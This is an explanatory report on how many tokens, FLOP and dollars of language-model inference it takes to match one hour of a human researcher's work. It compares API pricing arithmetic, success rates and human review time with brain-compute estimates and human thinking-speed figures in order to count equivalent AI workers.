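# How Many Tokens and How Much Inference Compute It Takes to Match an Hour of Human Scientific Work

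## What does it mean to match an hour of scientific work with inference?

Scientists now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write code, analyse data, search the literature and draft papers. This takes computing power, which is limited and costs money. To estimate how much research these models could do, we therefore need to know how much computing power they use to do the work that one human researcher does in an hour.

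Forecasters of AI progress use this rate to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. They divide the computing power that the company owns by the amount needed to match one human researcher. An estimate of that amount that is ten times too low makes the count of researchers ten times too high, and existing estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten.

### Tokens, FLOP and dollars

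Language models process text in pieces called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three quarters of a word, so a 6,000-word paper is roughly 8,000 tokens. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Input tokens are those the model receives, and output tokens are those it generates, including the reasoning trace, which is text that many models produce before they answer. Users of OpenAI's models do not see the trace but pay for it at the output rate, so a two-line answer can cost as much as one of several pages.

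Research work mostly involves agents, which are models that act in a loop, running a program, reading the result and deciding what to do next. At each step, the agent's earlier text goes back into the model as input. The provider can process that text once, store the results and reuse them. Text reused this way is called cached input, and it costs a small fraction of the usual price.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. A model consists of parameters, numbers that training has set. For each token, the computer performs one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use, which gives the standard approximation in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026):

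> FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The rule counts only active parameters because many large models leave most of their parameters idle for each token. A small routing network picks the few blocks of the model that process it. Mixtral 8x7B, the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token, and the compute it needs depends on the smaller number. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so it needs about 98 billion FLOP per token. The rule omits attention, the step that relates each token to the text before it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, adds a separate term for attention that grows with the length of that text, so the rule underestimates the compute needed for very long inputs.

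In an invented example, an agent has to re-run the statistics of a published ecology paper and check whether the main result holds without a few doubtful measurements. In one attempt, it reads 200,000 tokens of new input, rereads 1,000,000 tokens from the cache and writes 100,000. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, processing the 300,000 new input and output tokens takes 98 billion FLOP each, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP in total. The dollar cost depends on the API price, which is the public list price per token for programs that call the model. The prices below come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for one of the strongest models on sale.

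| Kind of token | Tokens in one attempt | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, peak price per million | Cost | Claude Fable 5.2, price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,000,000 | $0.044 | $0.04 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| New input | 200,000 | $1.32 | $0.26 | $8.00 | $1.60 |
| Output, with reasoning | 100,000 | $3.96 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | 1,300,000 | | $0.70 | | $5.80 |

(The parameter count describes a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the prices a later version, so the example assumes that the size stayed the same.)

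Price is only a rough measure of computation. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours for the same computation. Output tokens cost three times as much as new input tokens at DeepSeek and five times as much at Anthropic, although both take the same FLOP per token under the rule above. A model with cheaper tokens also may not be cheaper per task because, as OpenAI points out, models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens and reason at different lengths.

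### The researcher-hour

The unit of human work is the researcher-hour, which is the amount of work a competent researcher in the field completes in one hour, judged by the result. If the ecology re-analysis takes such a person four hours, it counts as four researcher-hours. An agent that does the same task has done four researcher-hours of work if its re-analysis is equally good and none if it is wrong, regardless of how long it ran or how many tokens it used.

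In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 220 professional tasks for which they had an expert's finished work and a record of the time it took. Another model then compared each AI output blind with the expert's. If the AI output won or tied, they credited the system with the expert's hours minus the time the system had taken. They gave no credit for a loss, but they included every run in the total energy use.

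The rule is strict enough to affect the answer, because a draft slightly worse than the expert's scores the same as gibberish. The tasks come from *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of office work from 44 occupations. When its graders looked again at the outputs with which OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to a human, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". A lower bar would have credited many of those hours. The answer also depends on which human the AI is compared with. When Zeinali and colleagues compared the same AI outputs with the work of experts who had used AI, the time saved per unit of energy fell by 65%, because those experts were quicker and their work was harder to equal. A researcher in 2026 who has an AI assistant likewise gets more done in an hour, so that hour is harder to match.

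### The conversion factor

The conversion factor is the inference that replaces one researcher-hour on a stated kind of task. Let *T* be the tokens that one attempt uses, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* the hours that the task takes a person. People also have to tell the agent what to do and check what comes back; let *h* be the hours they spend on that for each finished task. Then one researcher-hour costs

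> *T* / (*p* × *H*) tokens of inference, plus *h* / *H* hours of human time.

In the ecology example, *T* is 1.3 million tokens and *H* is four hours. If half of all attempts succeed, and one failure does not make the next more likely, the agent needs two attempts on average and uses 2.6 million tokens per good re-analysis. Dividing by four hours gives 650,000 tokens per researcher-hour, which costs $0.35 at DeepSeek's peak prices and $2.90 at Anthropic's. On the DeepSeek model, this takes about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP. Counting only output tokens would give 50,000 per researcher-hour for the same work, thirteen times fewer, so a token figure is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it includes.

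Erol, El and colleagues (2025) published the core of this formula in *Cost-of-Pass*. They divide the cost of one attempt by the chance of a correct answer, then compare the result with the fee of a human expert, whom they assume to be right nearly every time. Dividing by *H* as well converts the cost of a solved problem into the cost of an hour's worth of solved problems, so that long and short tasks can be compared.

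The human term is easy to forget, but it can be the larger of the two. Suppose a scientist spends 12 minutes writing instructions for the re-analysis and 24 minutes checking each attempt. Two attempts then take an hour of the scientist's attention, so *h* / *H* is a quarter, and each researcher-hour of work from the agent requires 15 minutes of human time. At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, that time costs $15, more than forty times the DeepSeek bill. Adding the two terms requires putting a price on the scientist's time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) advises against doing this by default because the right price depends on the setting. Waiting time also counts towards *h* if the scientist can do nothing else meanwhile. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, says one would have to measure the time spent prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand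 before predicting how much agents speed up research.

*GDPval* shows how much review and rework can reduce a model's speed advantage. Its experts took 404 minutes on the average task, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts in running time alone, but its work beat the human's only 39% of the time. Including review, and a full redo by hand after each failure, reduces the speedup to 1.12 times, or 1.39 times if the model gets repeated tries before the human steps in. *GDPval* acknowledges that this understates the model's advantage, since people get quicker at reviewing and improve their prompts after a failure. Newer models also fail less often. Yet Lijo calculates that even a flawless GPT-5 could not have exceeded a 3.6-times speedup, because an expert would still need 109 minutes to review its work.

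They remain as long as someone has to check the work. Lijo also calculates when a person could reasonably stop checking. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to repair it and ten hours to undo the damage of one that slips through, checking saves time until fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% sure that a model's error rate is below that threshold, someone must check 352 drafts of that kind of work and find no errors. If a second model does the checking instead, its tokens count toward *T*.

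### Running time

An agent-hour is one hour of running time of one AI agent, whatever it achieves. Companies can read agent-hours off their logs, but an agent-hour is a poor substitute for a researcher-hour because it doesn't measure progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. That ratio would be just as high if every agent had been stuck. The agents also had human help. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

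The error can also go the other way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent that finishes the ecology re-analysis in half an hour has done four researcher-hours of work in half an agent-hour. If it runs overnight and gets the answer wrong, it has used perhaps twelve agent-hours and done zero researcher-hours of work.

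METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, often causes the same confusion. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs or how many tokens it uses. Many readers mistakenly take a two-hour horizon to mean that the model can work unattended for two hours.

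### Where no amount of inference is enough

If *p* is zero, the formula divides by zero, and Erol and colleagues treat the cost as infinite. This makes sense because a model that can't do a task at any budget won't succeed with more attempts, so no number of tokens equals an hour of that work.

This case is common. METR examined GPT-5's performance on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate is near one half, so the formula gives about two attempts per task. But one attempt is enough for a third of the tasks, and there is no sign that any number would be enough for another third, so a conversion factor based on the average describes hardly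 any of the actual work.

Calling a factor undefined is always a judgment from limited evidence, though. METR makes six runs per task, and six failures out of six are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 39%. The runs also stop at a limit on time and tokens, and some that failed might succeed with higher limits. So *p* depends on the budget as well as the model, and "fails at any budget" means "has failed at every budget anyone has tried". If one step in twenty of a research project is beyond the model, a person still has to do that step, however cheap inference is on the other nineteen.

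### From computing power to a number of researchers

Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's GPT-5 traffic was equivalent to, counting workers in general rather than researchers. It divided the traffic, about 19 trillion tokens a day, by the tokens needed to match one person's eight-hour day. If a person goes through 240,000 tokens in that time, a figure based on the speed of human thought, the result is 80 million. If GPT-5 instead needs between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, as on METR's software tasks, the result is between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

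Epoch AI counts only tasks that the models can already do, so the count excludes work for which the factor is undefined. It also leaves out *h*. If every hour of AI work needed 15 minutes of human attention, as in the ecology example, 7 million digital workers would need 1.75 million people working full-time to instruct and check them. A company without those people could not use all 7 million workers, however many chips it owned.

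Epoch AI also divided the same machines' computing power by an estimate of the human brain's and got a very different number, about 100,000 workers.

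## How much computation does a human brain do in an hour?

Epoch AI's lower count assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second. The best-known source for this number is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

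Nobody can count the brain's FLOP directly, because as far as anyone knows the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. One of his example tasks is to review a *Nature* submission within a week, as well as an average peer reviewer would. He compares this approach to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

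His four methods give very different ranges:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the brain's mechanisms | Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Comparing brain regions with machines | Simple model of the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| | Neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| | Image-recognition networks | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Physical energy limits | The brain's 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
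| Communication capacity | Comparison with one computer chip | 10^14 or less |
| | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

### Modelling the brain's mechanisms

Carlsmith gives this method the most weight. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, cells that signal to each other with short electrical pulses called spikes. A spike reaches other neurons through connections called synapses, of which the brain has 10^14 to 10^15. Carlsmith assumes that the average neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times per second. Many earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100, but spikes cost energy. By one calculation that he cites, an average of 1.8 per second would already take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. This gives

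> 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, which covers a published estimate of 40 and leaves some margin. Multiplying by the number of spikes that reach synapses each second gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

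The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. Simulating all the neurons takes about 10^13 FLOP/s with the simple rule that artificial neural networks use, applied 100 times a second. A more realistic model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes about 10^15. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 10^17, but Carlsmith thinks it has more detail than the task requires. He guesses that learning adds 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. In his view, the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that spread through the tissue, add little because most of them are slower or less precisely targeted. To the nearest power of ten, the total stays between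 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

The main reason this range might be too low is that single neurons may be much more complicated than these models. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's calculation, about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of his range. He gives the result limited weight, partly because a smaller network might do as well. He also points out that a system, such as a hurricane, can take a lot of computation to predict without being able to do that much computation itself.

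Neuroscientists have since found more evidence that neurons are complex. PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* describes a "Functional Complexity Index" that a team from the Hebrew University and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam developed to compare human neurons with those of rats. The team found that one human cortical neuron has abilities comparable to a deep neural network's, according to BFHU's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*. In August 2026, Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* covered a study in which single neurons carried out several computations at once in their branches. These findings increase the computation needed to imitate a brain neuron by neuron. They increase the computation needed to match the brain's work only if that work depends on the neurons'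 complexity, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Comparing brain regions with machines

Another approach is to estimate how much computation a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that first processes what we see. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which takes about 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this to 10^14 per second for the brain. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Carlsmith widens the result to between 10^12 and 10^15.

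The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion. Neural networks that more fully predict how its cells fire need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for higher numbers, because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

Carlsmith also looks at the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, which would take the network 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much compute, and that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. In his summary, *New Report on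 How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he calls his estimates of these two inputs "very made-up". Other values he considers plausible give results as low as 10^13 or as high as 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Energy and communication

Landauer's principle gives a possible upper limit on the compute needed to match the brain. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Matching the brain could in theory take more than that, because a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, and several experts he spoke to were confident that it takes far less.

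The last method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain moves information no better than a V100, an Nvidia chip that performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. If the brain's computing power is also no better than the chip's, 10^14 FLOP/s is enough to match it. AI Impacts, a research group, compared the brain with eight supercomputers by how many links in a network each can follow per second. The supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link followed per second, and the same ratio would give the brain between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

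Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

### Why other estimates go much higher

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain, which means copying how it works as well as what it can do. Their estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model that follows single molecules. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for the three levels of detail that participants at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible. The same page cites a 2018 estimate of less than 10^15 FLOP/s by Eric Drexler, who, like Carlsmith, compared AI systems with brain functions. Much of the gap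 between 10^15 and 10^25 depends on whether the estimate is for copying how the brain works or only for matching what it can do.

Data movement also limits brain emulation, in addition to arithmetic. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that even the simplest simulation of a human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs, which would spend most of their time moving data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of real speed. At that rate, simulating one hour of brain activity would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours, and the model had only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses per neuron.

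Forecasters who estimate only the computation needed to match the brain's abilities have reached figures close to Carlsmith's. In the comments on *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nathan Helm-Burger writes that he also arrived at about 10^15 after several months of his own research with different sources. Steven Byrnes prefers 10^14. These are individual judgements, but they differ by much less than Carlsmith's reported uncertainty.

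### One hour in FLOP and in chips

At Carlsmith's central figure, an hour of brain computation is

> 10^15 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP

Forecasters often measure computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It can do about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so at full speed one chip would match one brain. In practice it runs language models much more slowly because it has to wait for data from memory. *Counting AGIs* cites an estimate that the H100 reaches about 15% of its theoretical maximum speed, and that future chips may approach 50%. The dollar figures below assume a hypothetical rent of $2 per chip-hour.

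| Brain estimate | FLOP in one hour | H100-hours at 15% of peak | Cost at 15% | H100-hours at 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10^16 | 0.07 (four minutes) | $0.13 | 0.02 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10^18 | 6.7 | $13 | 2 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10^20 | 670 | $1,300 | 200 |

So by the first method alone, an hour of brain computation could cost anywhere from less than a stamp to more than most researchers earn in a day. The central figure is enough computation to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro for about 37 million tokens, far more than anyone reads, writes or thinks in an hour.

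### Does this measure an hour of research?

3.6 × 10^18 FLOP would be the wrong conversion factor for research, because Carlsmith's estimate is for a computer running the right software. Today's models may need much more compute than that software or, on some tasks, much less. For example, the visual cortex has between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons, so its share of 10^15 FLOP/s would be 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. EfficientNet-B2 classifies ten images a second with a thousandth of that or less. The visual cortex does much more than classify images, but a system that only classifies images doesn't need compute for those other functions.

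While a scientist analyses data, her brain also controls her posture, processes everything in view and listens for the phone. A model that only analyses the data can skip this other work. It is hard to say how much computation that saves, because neuroscientists don't know what most of the brain's circuits do, or which of them a statistical analysis needs. Forecasters also disagree about whether language models use computation more or less efficiently than brains. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that GPT-3, a model from 2020, did more thinking per FLOP than the brain does, but commenters on the post dispute this.

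The hourly figure also leaves out training. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. People also have to learn. By about age 30, a brain has run for a billion seconds, which at 10^15 FLOP/s makes 10^24 FLOP. Spread over a career of 80,000 working hours, that adds about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP to each hour, more than three times the brain's own computation in that hour. A scientist's education produces only one scientist, but a company can run any number of copies of a trained model, so the training compute per hour of work can become very small.

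### Dividing computing power by brains

Forecasters use the brain estimate mostly to count AI workers, as Epoch AI did. *Counting AGIs* applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can. It assumes that the developer of the first AGI will run it on the computers that trained it. The largest training run that it expects to be possible before 2030 takes 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Over 100 days, that requires

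> 2 × 10^29 FLOP ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s

Dividing by 10^15 gives 23 million AGIs. This divisor is the weak step, and the post states that in this method "we simply assert the inference cost". With 10^13 or 10^17 instead, the same computers would run 2.3 billion or 230,000 AGIs. Epoch AI's 100,000 workers would likewise become 10 million or 1,000, and the higher figure exceeds its own median of 7 million.

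The post also considers AI that needs more computation than a person to reach the same result, perhaps because it has to correct its mistakes. If it needed 1,000 times as much, the 23 million would fall to 23,000. However, computers can run all day while a person works about eight hours, so the post considers it reasonable to triple the number of human workers that the machines replace. Epoch AI's division compares a full day of computing with a full day of brain activity. Counting eight-hour workdays instead would raise its result from 100,000 to about 350,000.

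*Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026), an economic analysis, starts from 100 million human-equivalent AGIs, roughly one for each H100-equivalent it forecasts. That ratio agrees with Carlsmith's central figure only if every chip runs at its peak. At 15% of peak, the same chips would support 15 million AGIs.

The computing power being divided is equally open to argument. Byrnes objected that a company with AGI could outbid everyone else for rented computers, so most of the world's chips would soon be running it. He would divide all the world's computing power, including home PCs, by 10^14 FLOP/s. The post's authors replied that long-term contracts would tie up some of those chips. Byrnes also expects that AGI won't be a large language model, and told them they could probably ignore his number if they were counting language models.

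## How many tokens does a person think in an hour, and why is that far below the brain estimate?

Anyone who wants to count language models can leave the brain's hardware aside and express a person's work in the models' own unit, the token. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, did this in Epoch AI's count of digital workers. They assume that people think at about 380 words per minute. At four tokens to three words, this gives

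> 380 words per minute × 60 minutes × 4/3 ≈ 30,000 tokens per hour

which is where Epoch AI's 240,000 tokens per working day come from. On a model of the size they assume for GPT-5, 30,000 tokens take between 200 and 1,200 times less computation than an hour of brain activity at Carlsmith's central estimate.

### Is 380 words a minute right?

Epoch AI gives no source for the 380 words. It says only that it prefers thinking speed to words spoken or written because people think much more than they speak or write. The blog post *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* reports a study in which 2,197 people wore audio recorders and spoke an average of 12,792 words a day. That is about 17,000 tokens, or a fourteenth of 240,000.

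The measured speeds of typing, talking and reading are all below 380 words per minute. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 120 words per minute for an advanced typist and 160 as the recommended speed for narrating a presentation. Adults read non-fiction at 238 words per minute, according to the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). People can also follow speech much faster than they normally talk. In an experiment described in PsyBlog's *How To Learn Information At Double Speed With No Decline In Comprehension* (2022), over 200 students watched a 15-minute lecture at different speeds. Their comprehension hardly suffered until the video ran at more than twice its normal speed, which is about 300 words per minute.

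Inner speech, the silent talking that many people do in their heads, comes closest to what Epoch AI wants to measure, but it is also the hardest to time. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, 20 adults made up sentences and timed themselves saying them aloud or silently. The silent sentences were slightly faster, perhaps because the speakers did not have to move their mouths. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* converts a measurement of this kind from syllables into about 260 words per minute. Self-timing is a weak method, and the study recommends checking it with physical measurements, but a different task gave similar results. In three experiments reported in *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, participants counted aloud and silently. Those who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in their heads, and participants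 got further silently in only one experiment.

| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 120 | 9,600 |
| Narrating a presentation | 160 | 13,000 |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | 19,000 |
| Inner speech in full sentences | about 260 | 21,000 |
| Following a lecture at double speed | about 300 | 24,000 |
| Epoch AI's thinking speed | 380 | 30,000 |

One argument for a figure above 260 is that people don't always think in full sentences. *The ConDialInt Model* describes a range from "expanded" inner speech, which has the grammar and sounds of spoken language, to a much more abbreviated "condensed" kind. If two condensed words carry the meaning of a ten-word sentence, a person gets through ideas faster than any of these speeds suggest. The experiments above timed only speech that participants could have said aloud.

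But inner speech isn't continuous either. Psychologists have sampled it by giving people a beeper that goes off at random, then asking what was in their minds just before. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) describe one participant who was silently giving herself a pep talk while straightening her hair. In such studies, people were talking to themselves in only 20 to 23% of the sampled moments, with large differences between individuals. At 260 words per minute for 23% of the time, inner speech comes to about 4,800 tokens per hour.

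Most of the words that pass through a researcher's head come from reading. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* counts 381,000 tokens in a software engineer's 16 waking hours, using a deliberately language-heavy day that includes music, television and social media. The 4.7 hours of reading at work account for about 97,000 of them. Adding half of the day's conversation and half of its inner speech brings the working day to about 190,000 tokens, or 24,000 per hour. Xie and Alanwar note that silent reading activates brain areas that respond to voices, so even this figure may count some words twice.

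So 380 words a minute looks somewhat high for an average working hour, though nobody has measured the rate directly. As a count of words, it is still unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of a few, and a lower figure would widen the gap with the brain estimate.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measure human speed in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They start with the typist:

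> 2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A character of English text carries only about one bit because a reader can guess many letters before seeing them. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

Tasks without typing give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised binary digits took in 5. Zheng and Meister conclude that people generally operate at about 10 bits per second, although their table lists 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech.

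*Ultra Instinct* (2025) equates 10 bits per second with one token per second, or 3,600 per hour, assuming a vocabulary of 1,024 equally likely tokens. Ordinary English tokens are more predictable and carry about four bits each, at four characters per token. Ten bits per second is then 2.5 tokens per second, or 9,000 per hour, which is roughly the typist's speed. Epoch AI's 380 words per minute would be about 32 bits per second, which is three times the general figure of 10 but within the range for reading.

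*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes per second. It counts which key someone presses but not how hard they press it, so it doesn't show how much processing a task takes. Suppose an ecologist studies a plot for an hour and then decides whether to keep a doubtful measurement. If both decisions were equally likely, she has produced one bit, even if she thought hard all hour. A model that replaces her may have to write thousands of tokens to reach the same decision. Ten bits per second is therefore a useful check on how fast people turn information into actions, but not a conversion factor.

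Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, whom Xie and Alanwar cite, also dispute the limit itself. They object that it seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. The objection hardly matters for a data analyst, but it does for a biologist who dissects embryos, because controlling movement is a large part of that job.

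### What words leave out

Much scientific thinking doesn't happen in words. Xie and Alanwar report that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic and algebra and work out what other people are thinking. Reading computer code uses the brain's language areas weakly or not at all. Adults who say they have little inner speech do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but equally well on other tasks.

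Images are harder still to count, because the total depends on whether we count everything a picture shows or only what the viewer takes from it. At Epoch AI's rate, the ecologist would use 84 tokens in ten seconds of looking at a scatter plot. Xie and Alanwar mention a compression method that redraws a realistic picture from a caption and a little extra data, at 0.003 bits per pixel. A picture of a million pixels would then take 3,000 bits, or about 750 tokens at four bits each. If she looked at one such picture a minute, the pictures would add 45,000 tokens per hour, more than all her words. Zheng and Meister would object that she takes in far less. People see sharply only near the point they are looking at, even though they feel that they see everything in detail, and dinner guests who close their eyes recall little of the room. At 10 bits per second, she would take in only 100 bits, or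 25 tokens, from ten seconds with the plot.

The token count also omits unconscious work. Zheng and Meister consider whether the brain takes in a lot of information that never reaches awareness. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes learned only about two bits, enough to specify which quarter of all possible angles to expect. But that calculation concerns learning from what we see, so it reveals little about the unconscious work of a scientist who puts a problem aside and wakes up with the answer. They also point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. But a grandmaster considers only a few of the legal moves, and picking out those few may take much more computation than going through them in words.

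A model's tokens also omit most of its computation, which happens inside the network before any token appears. There is no reason one token of human thought should equal one token from GPT-5. Epoch AI gives the example of translation, which GPT-5 does with far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest.

### From tokens to 7 million workers

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many tokens GPT-5 produces per day. The first starts with OpenAI's hardware, which in autumn 2025 had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips. OpenAI used 44% of it, or 480,000 chips' worth, to run models. Epoch AI assumed that these chips achieve 5 to 30% of their maximum speed, which gives about 10^25 FLOP per day. It guessed that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters and so needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing the daily FLOP by the FLOP per token gives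 roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day.

The second method starts from ChatGPT's usage, which was about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter more for programs that call the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI divided this total by a person's daily tokens, which it estimated from thinking speed and from METR's software tasks, and got a median of 7 million workers. That median implies about 340,000 tokens for each hour of human work. This is eleven times Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, so in effect it takes eleven GPT-5 tokens to replace one token of human thought. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, the tokens for one hour of work cost $3.40, while a software engineer might earn $50 to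 $100 in an hour.

The estimate counts workers by the amount of work done, regardless of how fast each copy of the model runs. A large model can generate about 50 tokens per second in a single stream, according to the rough calculation in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. At that speed it writes 30,000 tokens in ten minutes and 340,000 in just under two hours. So one of Epoch AI's "workers" could take longer than a person to do the same work, even though it writes much faster than a person thinks.

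A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) used the expected supply of memory chips to estimate that the AI hardware produced worldwide over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion for cheap models. These counts of agents still have to be converted into researcher-hours.

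### Comparing tokens with the brain

Multiplying the token counts by 100 to 600 billion FLOP puts all the estimates in the same unit:

| Basis of the estimate | Tokens per human hour | FLOP per human hour | How many times smaller than the brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 30,000 | 3 × 10^15 to 1.8 × 10^16 | 200 to 1,200 |
| Epoch AI's median | 340,000 | 3.4 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 | 18 to 110 |
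| METR's software tasks | 100,000 to 1 million | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 | 6 to 360 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | | 3.6 × 10^18 | 1 |

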